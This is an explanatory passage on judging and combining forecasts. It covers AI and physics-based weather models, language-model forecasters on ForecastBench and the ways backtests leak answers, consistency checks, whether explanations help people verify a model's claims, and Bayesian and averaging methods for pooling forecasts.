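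A bigger limitation is that the trial covered only one season, and the forecast for that season was right. Suppose that, compared with following its own expectations, a household gains G in a year when the forecast is right and loses H in a year when it is wrong. If the forecast is right 73% of the time, as the backcast suggests, the household gains on average as long as H is less than 2.7 times G (0.73/0.27). Fifty years is a short record, so the true rate could easily be 65%, which would lower the limit to 1.9. The trial provides an estimate of G but not of H. H may well be modest, since farmers moved only part of the way towards the forecast and their own expectations were often wrong too.

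### Forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent weekly forecasts of the local monsoon onset to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Unlike the Telangana forecast, these drew on machine-learning weather models. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain how they built the forecasts. They forecast the first substantial wet spell not followed by a long dry spell, because farmers who plant in a false start can lose the crop. They gave probabilities instead of a single date so that farmers could decide for themselves how much risk to take. A 30% chance of a false start may be too risky for a family that lives off its crop but acceptable to one with a secure outside income.

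Aitken and colleagues judged the forecasts against what farmers would otherwise have believed, because some farmers will take a forecast at face value and benefit only if it is better than those beliefs. This standard is more demanding than the historical average, which forecasters often use, because a farmer also knows whether the rains have already come. In one region, the historical distribution of dates gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by then, the chance rises to 42%, and a useful forecast has to improve on that figure.

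The machine-learning models did not reliably do so more than a week ahead. The researchers used two, which they had selected using the tests in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). One was Google's NGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, and the other was AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). NGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident, so the researchers blended both models with the updated historical odds, using past seasons to decide how much weight to give each at each forecast range.

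In tests on 2000–2024, the blend's Brier score for the week ahead was about 15% better than that of the updated odds alone, and it remained better by a smaller margin up to four weeks ahead. The models had trained on many of those years, which could have inflated these results. In a second test on 1965–1978, which predates their training data, the gains were smaller and extended three weeks ahead.

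The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. Aitken and colleagues report that the forecasts predicted the dry period and had a Brier score about 20% better than the historical average. They argue that the historical average is too easy a comparison, but the blend also beat the updated odds that year. The team publicly archived the forecasts as it made them, so others can check the scores. Still, the test covered only one season in 28 areas, each roughly 200 km across, and in seven of them the rains had begun before the first forecast went out.

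These scores measure the forecasts, not what farmers gained from them. Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's harvests could not show whether farmers gained either. A cautious farmer might respond to a forecast by buying drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year, and the protection could leave her better off even if her average profit falls. They propose checking whether farmers change their decisions, reasoning that people who understand a forecast will do so only if it helps them.

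This works only if farmers understand how reliable the forecast is. The builder with the overconfident forecaster also changed her decisions, and she lost money as a result. Aitken and colleagues provide evidence of calibration, which addresses part of this problem. The focus groups that helped shape the messages can only partly show whether millions of farmers read the probabilities correctly. The Telangana trial is encouraging, but its farmers received a range of dates from a visitor who also explained the forecast's record.

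### Machine learning beside physics

Weather services elsewhere are adding machine learning to models that simulate the atmosphere with equations. ECMWF began operating its machine-learning global system on 25 February 2025, according to the University of Reading's *numerical weather prediction* pages. The Met Office still relies on a physics-based model for its operational forecasts, although it has long used machine learning in parts of the process. It is developing FastNet, a machine-learning model, with the Alan Turing Institute.

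*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) compares a machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, with a physics-based benchmark, ECMWF's operational ensemble. The ensemble is a set of simulations that start from slightly different conditions to produce a range of possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather gives only a single forecast, so researchers used statistical methods to turn it into probabilities. The best version beat the ensemble up to about 100 hours (four days) ahead. The ensemble was better beyond about 150 hours, and there was no significant difference in between. Pangu-Weather's accuracy also depended significantly on the statistical method used. This was a research comparison against an operational system, so it does not show how two live services would compare.

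If the pattern holds more widely, a weather service has good reason to run both kinds of model. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) suggests that the best forecasts may come from combining machine learning's accuracy on large weather patterns with physics-based detail at small scales. It also warns that machine-learning models are harder to explain. That makes it harder for meteorologists to find out why a forecast failed, but it matters less to the public, who could not follow the equations in physics-based models either.

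### What people say and what they do

In a 2026 study, the Met Office surveyed over 6,000 UK adults about physics-based and machine-learning weather forecasts. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* reports that 87.7% were confident in the physics-based forecasts and 49.4% in the machine-learning ones. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* instead gives about 80% and 40% for confidence in making decisions with them. Neither account explains why these figures differ, but the gap between the two kinds of forecast is close to 40 points in both.

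About 78% of respondents thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, and about 45% thought machine-learning forecasts would be. Part of this gap reflects uncertainty rather than distrust. Roughly a fifth of respondents said they did not know how accurate the machine-learning forecasts would be, compared with less than 1% for the physics-based ones. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are about 79% and 56%, which narrows the gap from 33 points to 23. Edward Pope, who led the study, called this "rational scepticism" about forecasts that the public has had little chance to use.

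The survey measured how people expect to feel about a forecast, but they may act differently when they have one. The Met Office also asked people how they had responded to its red warning for extreme heat in June 2026. In the affected area, 96% knew of the warning and 97% of those said they had acted on it, or about 93% of everyone there. These answers are closer to evidence of behaviour, but they are self-reported and concern a forecast from a familiar source. The Telangana farmers are better evidence because they changed how much land they planted based on a forecast they had never used before. Laboratory experiments on whether people avoid algorithms also measure choices directly.

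### Why weather is a favourable case

Daily weather forecasts are unusually easy to check. Each day brings a new outcome to compare with the forecast, so a poor forecaster soon has a poor record. Anyone can measure the rain, whatever readers of the forecast decided to do, and carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. If a heat warning prevents deaths, the number of deaths is a bad test of the forecast, but the weather service can still check the temperature it predicted.

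The psychiatrist, the parole board and the election forecaster each lack at least one of these advantages, and even weather and climate forecasts lose them over longer periods. The monsoon begins once a year, so a forecaster needs decades to collect as many outcomes as a daily rain forecast provides in two months. A planner deciding how high to build a flood barrier for the 2060s cannot wait for even one outcome, and a model's record on next week's rain would be of limited help to her. The Royal Statistical Society's *CCTF publish new explainer* explains that short-range forecasts depend mostly on current conditions, while climate projections depend more on slow-changing factors such as ocean heat and carbon dioxide.

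## What can be checked before the outcome is known?

Few users of forecasts can compare them with outcomes every day, as a weather service can. Before they act, they can still look up the forecaster's record on other questions, test whether its probabilities are consistent with one another, and ask for an explanation. Any of these checks can expose a bad forecaster, but a forecaster can pass all of them and still be wrong about the current question.

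### The record of language-model forecasters

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a probability for almost any event, including one-off political events for which nobody has built a specialised model. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

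Expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model when Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced the test in *ForecastBench* (2025). Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best specialised AI systems now score 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special tuning score just over 61.

In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds call the scale the Brier Index. It equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher scores are better.

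| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 |

A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that then happened and 31.1% to every event that did not. The score is not the percentage of forecasts that were right, because a forecaster who gave 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side of 50% every time and score only 51.

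Kučinskas and colleagues at first claimed that the index, like the Brier score, always rewards people for stating what they believe. The Forecasting Research Institute later accepted that this was wrong. On a single question, someone who believes the chance is 70% expects an index of 58 if she states 70%, but 70 if she states 100%. The error does not affect the ranking, which is the same as under the Brier score.

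Like the Brier score, the index depends on how hard the questions are, so a ranking based on it is fair only if the forecasters faced the same questions or equally hard ones. Harford points out that these forecasters did not, since the superforecasters answered one set in 2024 and the AI systems are answering another today. It is much easier to predict whether Scotland will declare independence within a few weeks than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030.

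ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty, so a forecaster's score can change without any new forecasts. In March 2026 the superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems 67.9. The superforecasters' score has since fallen to 68.9, although they have made no new forecasts. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), traces a similar fall on the market questions. The index for those questions depends partly on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, and the pool became harder. An index from spring is therefore not comparable with one from autumn. Dominus also found that the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 questions with known outcomes.

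In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Kučinskas and colleagues had extrapolated in March that this would happen around May 2027, with a range of April 2026 to May 2028. Failing to find a difference does not prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute warned that its comparison grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which is not how superforecasters normally work.

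A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the main weakness, because humans and machines answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the top ten bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two leads are close to a tie, and the summer lead is far from statistically significant. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. In a separate Metaculus contest that ended in September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These results make rough parity between humans and machines on such questions fairly credible, despite the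 problems with ForecastBench's comparison.

### Skill or a copied price

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see a recent market price before they answer. Dominus calculated that someone who submitted that price as their forecast would score about 71. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None was demonstrably better after Dominus adjusted for the number of entries tested, although the superforecasters and the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, came close.

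ForecastBench also runs some basic language models with and without the market price. They score 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than a coin flip. These models lack the search tools and other aids that the best entrants use, so the result does not show how well the best entrants would do without a price. Still, someone with a question that nobody is betting on, such as whether a particular supplier will go bankrupt, should ask for the system's record on questions without a market price.

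### How backtests leak answers

Live tests take months, and a buyer wants to know now whether a forecaster is any good, so developers run backtests. They ask the system about past events and try to restrict it to what was known beforehand. Much of the monsoon forecasting record that researchers gave farmers in Telangana came from a backtest. Keeping later information from a formula with a fixed list of climate inputs is easier than keeping it from a language model trained on much of the internet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can reach a model during a backtest.

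The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A researcher who runs a backtest in 2025 can include this question only if its answer is already known, and the only answer that could be known by then is "no". A system that can tell when the test is taking place can infer this without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed a shortcut like this.

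Leaks on that scale can matter. Suppose the answers to 10% of the questions have leaked, and a forecaster gets those exactly right but has a Brier score of 0.15 on the rest. Its average Brier score improves to 0.135, and its index rises from 61.3 to 63.3. That gain is about three-quarters of the gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters in March 2026.

Another problem arises when researchers write the questions afterwards from old news reports, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues showed that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

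Many systems also search the web, and search engines enforce date limits badly. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to the nine months before the announcement. They still got a page that mentioned the prize, with a claimed date of January. Even when pages are dated correctly, the selection of results can leak later information, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned articles on American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only when rioters stormed the US Capitol in 2021.

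A model tested only on events after its stated training cutoff may still have learned some of the outcomes in training. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing about anything later. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The researchers could not rule out a lucky guess, since the press had already discussed a possible visit.

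Backtested results can depend on adjustments to the forecasts and may not hold on other questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has beaten human forecasters, describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). Its developers had rescaled its probabilities but not the crowd's, and without rescaling it scored 0.0999. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

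A prospective test, in which forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome, prevents all of these leaks. It does not stop a model from copying human forecasts, and it can reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine an entrant in 2023 who picks one candidate to win the next presidential election and bases every other forecast about 2025 on that guess. If the race is even, the entrant has a 50% chance of an excellent score and is more likely to rank first than a calibrated forecaster. A buyer should therefore look for good results over several unrelated rounds.

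The track record should also come from the version of the system being sold. Start-ups improve their forecasters by re-running them on past questions, the Hindustan Times reports, so if information about the outcomes leaks into those runs, it can affect the system itself as well as its score. Live results since the last major change are the best evidence, but there will be few of them if the developer changes the system often.

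### Questions the record does not cover

AI systems do best on questions that depend on data. In July 2026, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on ForecastBench's early results for data-series questions, while only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry were ahead on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models are especially suited to looking up figures and working out base rates, whereas market questions more often call for judgement about something new.

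Decisions often depend on conditional questions, about what would happen if someone took a particular action, which these tests rarely include. An official who is thinking of cutting police budgets, for example, has to know how crime would change if she did. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), which draws on conversations with the institute's staff, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought that the systems still trailed top superforecasters.

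Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the official's question. Suppose recessions usually follow a certain party's victories. The party may cause them, or voters may turn to it when the economy is already failing. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI systems can tell these explanations apart. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they cannot do with an election.

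Forecasts about AI have been poor, with both people and machines tending to underestimate its progress. One example from Astral Codex Ten is a 5% chance, given in summer 2026, that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. One such miss proves little, and some experts think the misses may amount to a single large error because AI's abilities advance together. AI systems have no track record for forecasts over decades. Even when some outcomes are known, a record can have gaps. For example, a parole board never sees how the prisoners it turned down would have behaved if released.

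The psychiatrist's question is conditional too, since she has to compare her patient's risk at home with his risk in hospital. A model's high rank on ForecastBench would be almost no evidence of its skill at this comparison.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

Some errors show up before the outcome is known, because probabilities have to obey the rules of arithmetic. To check for them, someone can ask a model several questions about a bill, each in a separate conversation so that the model cannot adjust one answer to match another.

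| Questions | Answers | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes; the bill does not pass | 60%, 60% | The two must add up to 100% |
| The bill passes; it passes and a court upholds it | 30%, 40% | The second cannot exceed the first |
| The bill passes by June; it passes by December | 35%, 25% | The later deadline cannot be less likely |
| The bill passes; a court upholds it if it passes; both | 50%, 40%, 35% | The third must be 50% × 40% = 20% |

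In every row, at least one answer must be wrong, although the check does not show which. Someone who relied on the first row might pay 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if the bill passes and another 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if it does not. She would spend 120 and receive 100 whether or not the bill passed.

Inconsistency also reduces accuracy, because for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set has a better (lower) Brier score under every possible outcome. In the first row, one forecast will miss by 0.6 and the other by 0.4, so their average Brier score will be 0.26 whether or not the bill passes. Lowering both to 50% would guarantee a score of 0.25. In the second row, changing both answers to 35% improves the average score whether the bill fails, passes and survives in court, or passes and is struck down.

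The guaranteed improvement is small, however. When the probabilities given to an event and its opposite add up to more than 100%, the improvement is a quarter of the square of the excess. An excess of 20 points gives an improvement of 0.01, and an excess of 10 points gives 0.0025. For comparison, the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems was 0.017 in March 2026.

Inconsistency matters more as a sign that the answer depends on how the question is worded. In the first row, the model gives the bill a 60% chance of passing under one wording, but its answer to the other wording implies a 40% chance. If a company will move its factory when the chance exceeds 50%, the wording would determine whether it moves. A company with a 20% threshold would move in both cases and could ignore the discrepancy. A user can therefore ask the same question in several ways and see whether the answers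 fall on different sides of her threshold.

Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A forecaster who gives a bill a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing is consistent, even if such bills pass only a third of the time. A gambler who picks a winner for the presidential election and derives every other forecast from that choice is also consistent, but half the time nearly all of those forecasts will be badly wrong. A developer could also make any model pass the first test by asking it only for the probability that an event will happen, then subtracting that from 100% to get the probability that it won't. This would hide the inconsistency without adding any information about the event. Comparing several models does provide another forecast to check against, but the models may share the same mistake.

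### When an explanation helps

A model can also explain how it reached its forecast. Ideally, the explanation would help people follow the model when it is right and reject its forecast when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations do this only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that it matters little whether the explanations faithfully describe how the model works.

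Their main example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that there is a way through, a person cannot tell whether this is true without solving the maze herself. If the system also highlights a route, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Suppose the system finds a valid route through 80 of 100 mazes and offers a faulty one for the rest, while the person would solve 85 on her own. She can confirm the 80 valid routes and work on the other 20 mazes herself. If she solves those at her usual rate, she gets 17 and finishes with 97, more than either could manage alone.

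The most common explanations of a model's forecast list the factors that influenced it most. For example, an explanation might show that a prisoner's age and earlier arrests raised his predicted risk of reoffending. Parole officers who already thought those factors important feel reassured, while others may find it easiest to explain away their disagreement with the model. Neither group has learned whether this prisoner will reoffend, but the explanation can still reveal an obvious error, such as an arrest that belongs to someone else.

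Fok and Weld collected 29 tests of explanations and recorded whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Tests | Joint performance better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people also outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. In other experiments, people did better with explanations than unaided, but the AI was much better than the people, who could have gained by following it blindly. In several, the mere presence of an explanation increased trust.

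The pattern is striking but rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had been published. The successful tests also used mazes, trivia and questions about texts, which already have correct answers that someone can find, and these tasks may have suited teamwork for other reasons. The tests that involved forecasts, of share prices, loans and reoffending, were all among the failures.

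Fok and Weld's five successes, the studies in which explanations led people to rely on the AI appropriately, include a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which the explanation was a highlighted path. The experiment is good evidence against the view that explanations always make people overrely on a model, but it fits Fok and Weld's argument, because anyone can check a path. Checking the path can prove that the maze has a way through, but finding a fault in it does not rule out another route.

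Nobody can check a forecast in this way. The psychiatrist could confirm the facts in an explanation, but not that they justify a forecast of 20%.

### A transparent model that staff overruled

A field experiment at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, shows that understanding a model can make decisions worse. Employees there decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes how Kellogg, DeStefano and colleagues compared two sources of advice. For half of the decisions, the advice came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which anyone could follow. For the other half, it came from a hard-to-interpret machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

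Employees accepted the opaque model's advice more often than the simple model's. When the simple model recommended something surprising, they looked for the reason, made up a story about what had gone wrong and overruled it. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. Employees could see exactly how the simple model's average was calculated, but they could not learn from this what customers would buy the next week.

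The experiment does not isolate the effect of transparency, because the models used different data and employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque one. The researchers attribute the opaque model's acceptance both to employees' inability to look for faults in how it worked and to the trust they placed in it because of their colleagues' involvement. That trust might be sensible if the colleagues tested the model well. Still, the result shows that people may reject good advice because they can see how a model produced it. They may also accept bad advice if it comes with a plausible explanation.

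### Questioning the model

Someone who cannot check a whole argument may be able to check parts of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) borrows an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The language model makes a claim, and the person repeatedly picks a detail, asks the model to support it and checks the reply. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, but rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first.

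Suppose a false claim would pass each check at most 75% of the time, whatever the model replies. It would then pass 11 checks in a row at most 4.2% of the time. But true claims can also fail, because the model may answer a fair question badly or the person may make a mistake. If a true claim passes each check 97% of the time, it passes all 11 only 72% of the time. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones.

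The guarantee depends on conditions that are hard to meet outside a few technical fields. The claim must be definitely true or false. Someone must also know in advance how often a false claim could pass a check, even if the model is trying to deceive, and how often the person checking makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule against fixed records. If the schedule has 200 requirements and breaks only one, each random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the error. The organiser would need about 600 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, so she would do better to go through all 200 requirements in order. Random checks save work only if a false claim is wrong in many places or the test is designed so that a single error shows up in many places.

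Nobody has yet shown that people can use the method reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested it only with a second language model in place of a person. Answers that this verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the researchers had told the other model to defend. Earlier experiments they cite give reason for caution about human verifiers. In one, people who each judged a single step of an argument disagreed widely, and their combined verdict was unreliable. In another, explanations from a language model made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

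The psychiatrist cannot establish whether a 20% risk of self-harm is true or false, so it does not meet the first condition. Some of the claims behind it do. For example, she or a colleague could check the hospital's files to see whether about 200 of 1,000 past patients with similar scores harmed themselves.

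## How should a forecast be combined with other information?

People who receive a forecast usually know something else about the case. A hospital doctor deciding whether to send a patient home may have a model's estimate of the patient's chance of returning within a month, her own impression from the ward, and a colleague's opinion. How she should combine them depends mainly on how much they rely on the same information.

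### A forecast as evidence

*Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) proposed that a decision-maker treat an expert's opinion as evidence and apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 50% is odds of 1. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Here the evidence is that this particular forecaster gave this particular number.

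Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients return within a month, a base rate of 20%. The model forecasts a 50% chance of return for 80 of the 200 patients who return and 80 of the 800 who do not. That is 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The base rate is equivalent to odds of 0.25, and multiplying these by 4 gives odds of 1, or 50%. If a forecaster is calibrated, this calculation always gives the stated forecast.

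If the forecaster is not calibrated, the calculation corrects the forecast. Suppose the model had given a 50% chance to 80 of the patients who return and 160 of those who do not. The likelihood ratio would be 2, and the doctor should put the chance at 33%. If the model gave 50% to the same share of both groups, that forecast would provide no evidence.

Now suppose the doctor learns that the patient's daughter, who looks after him, is about to move abroad. Such news turns up for 15% of patients who return and 5% of those who do not, so it is three times as likely if the patient will return. Without the model, the doctor would put the odds of his return at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

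She can multiply both ratios if the model did not use this news and the two sources are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that the forecast is unrelated to whether a carer is leaving, both among patients who return and among those who do not. The odds are then 0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3, or 75%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of the 160 patients with a forecast of 50%, 80 returned and 80 did not. Among those who returned, 12 were losing a carer, compared with 4 among those who did not. So 12 of the 16 patients who had this forecast and were losing a carer returned.

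If she averaged the model's 50% with her own 43%, she would get 46%, which is lower than the model's forecast even though her news makes a return more likely. Both numbers are well above the base rate, but for different reasons. Combining those reasons should give a forecast above 50%, but an average can never exceed the higher of the two numbers.

Multiplying the two probabilities directly can also go wrong. *Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on Morris's framework, proves that for a continuous quantity a decision-maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by her own and rescale the result. If the doctor applied this rule to the odds and multiplied the model's 1 by her own 0.75, she would get 43%, the same probability she had before seeing the forecast. Both numbers include the base rate, so she has to divide by the base-rate odds of 0.25 once. This gives odds of 1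 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, which is 75% again.

### Information the model has already used

Suppose instead that a social worker had recorded the daughter's plans and the model used that note. The 50% forecast would already reflect those plans, so the doctor should stay at 50%. If the doctor raised it to 75%, she would count the same fact twice.

Partial overlap between the model's information and the doctor's is probably more common. The model may have no record of the daughter's plans but may use missed appointments, which are more frequent when a carer is preparing to leave. The doctor then needs a likelihood ratio calculated only among patients with a forecast of 50%, which is how many times more common a departing carer is in those who return than in those who do not.

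| What the model used | Likelihood ratio among patients with a 50% forecast | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the daughter's plans | 3 | 75% |
| Missed appointments, which partly reflect them | 1.5 | 60% |
| The social worker's note | 1 | 50% |

She needs to know which row applies only if her action threshold lies between these estimates, for example at 65%. She then has to find out what information the model used. A supplier can list the inputs of a simple formula, but it is much harder to say which parts of a patient's file a language model used when it was given the whole file.

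The doctor can also double count the forecast if she sees it before forming an opinion. Her own estimate may then already reflect part of it, and combining the two would count that part again. She can avoid this by writing down her estimate before she looks at the forecast.

Agreement between models raises the same problem. Suppose that several calibrated models each give this patient 50%.

| Number of models that give 50% | Estimate if their evidence is conditionally independent | Estimate if they all used the same evidence |
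|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% |

A decision-maker cannot tell from the three forecasts alone which column is right. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* also finds that the combined answer is quite sensitive to how much the sources depend on one another.

The main practical objection to using Bayes' rule to combine expert opinions is that someone who needs to ask experts is poorly placed to judge how likely each possible set of answers is. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, imagines a policymaker who must plan London's flood defences for fifty years and asks ten experts whether the Thames will rise by more than 50 cm. Even if each expert answered only yes or no, there would be 1,024 possible sets of answers. The policymaker would have to estimate the probability of each set twice, once assuming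 the river will rise that far and once assuming it won't. Roussos considers the Bayesian approach insufficient for such cases and cautiously recommends averaging the experts' opinions.

### Three ways of pooling forecasts

Averaging makes sense when forecasters have much the same information and differ because of random error. Two doctors who read the same notes might give estimates of 40% and 50% only because one was in a gloomier mood. Neither has separate evidence to add, and averaging their estimates cancels some of the random error.

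| Rule | Formula for forecasts p and q | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | (p + q)/2 | Similar information, random errors | Separate evidence, which should push the answer further from the base rate |
| Log-odds average | Average ln(p/(1 − p)) and ln(q/(1 − q)), then convert back | Small probabilities that differ by a large factor | One reckless forecast near 0% or 100% dominates |
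| Accuracy weighting | wp + (1 − w)q, with w set from past errors | A long shared record and clear differences in accuracy | A short record, or conditions that have changed |

The first two rules give nearly the same answer for moderate probabilities. For example, both combine 50% and 43% into 46%. They differ for rare events. If one engineer puts the chance of a dam failure at 10% and another at 0.1%, the linear average is about 5%, which mostly reflects the higher estimate, while the log-odds average is about 1%. The log-odds average treats a tenfold difference in odds as equally important anywhere on the scale, so a single forecast of exactly 0% would make the average 0%, however many other forecasts were included.

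Even calibrated forecasts can have a poorly calibrated average, a result that Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) credit to Ranjan and Gneiting in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. Suppose two forecasters are each like the better-informed one in the earlier readmission table, who gave 60% to a group of 40 patients and 10% to the other 60, and their evidence is independent given whether a patient is readmitted. When both give 60%, Bayes' rule puts the chance of readmission at 84%, and when both give 10%, it puts it at 3%. The average is still 60% in the first case and 10% in the second. One forecaster alone has a Brier score of 0.15. Averaging the two forecasts improves the score to 0.129, and combining them with Bayes' rule improves it to 0.111.

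Some forecasters therefore extremize, pushing the average further from 50%. Peng and colleagues describe a method by Satopää and colleagues in which a single number determines how far the average is moved. But extremizing can backfire when the base rate is far from 50%. The doctor's average of 46% is below 50%, so doubling its log-odds would lower it to 43%. If she instead doubled its distance in log-odds from the 20% base rate, she would get 75%, the correct answer for conditionally independent evidence.

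Taking a fixed average can also conflict with trusting each forecaster individually. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson 2026) reports a proof by Dmitri Gallow that the doctor cannot consistently adopt either forecaster's probability if she hears it alone, think that the two might disagree, and plan to take a fixed average if they do. Suppose she would adopt 60% on hearing it from the first forecaster alone, but would average in the second forecast if she heard that too. She must then expect the second forecast to be 60% on average whenever the first is 60%. The same must be true in reverse, and both conditions can hold only if the two forecasters always agree.

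Weatherson also describes a case in which the right answer does lie between two forecasts, but not at any fixed point. One forecaster has all of the other's evidence and more, but the listener does not know which. The more extreme forecast is then more likely to come from the better-informed forecaster. If one gives 75% and the other 95%, Weatherson's formula yields about 94%, well above the average of 85%. This result holds only if both forecasters use their evidence perfectly. In practice, the more extreme forecaster may just be overconfident.

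### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The obvious improvement on a simple average is to give more weight to the forecaster with the better record. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers this way, using past errors to set the weights. They found that the combination could have a lower average squared error than either set alone.

If two forecasts have typical errors a and b, and the correlation between their errors is r, the best weight on the first is (b² − rab)/(a² + b² − 2rab). For example, if one forecast of next week's hospital admissions is typically off by 10 patients and another by 15, then a is 10 and b is 15.

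| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Typical error with best weights | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.8 | 124% | 9.8 | 11.9 |

Equal weights do worse than the better forecast alone in the last two rows. In the bottom row, the weaker forecast gets a weight of minus 24% because the two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction and the weaker one misses by more. If the weaker forecast is higher than the better one, both are probably too high, so the hospital should use a number a little below the better forecast.

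These weights are best only if the hospital knows the typical errors and the correlation, but it has to estimate them from past forecasts. In practice, simple averages often do better than estimated weights, a result forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues explain in *The forecast combination puzzle* that estimated weights contain errors of their own. When those errors are independent of the new forecasts, they add a penalty equal to the variance of the estimated weight multiplied by the variance of the gap between the forecasts. A simple average avoids this penalty because its weights don't have to be estimated.

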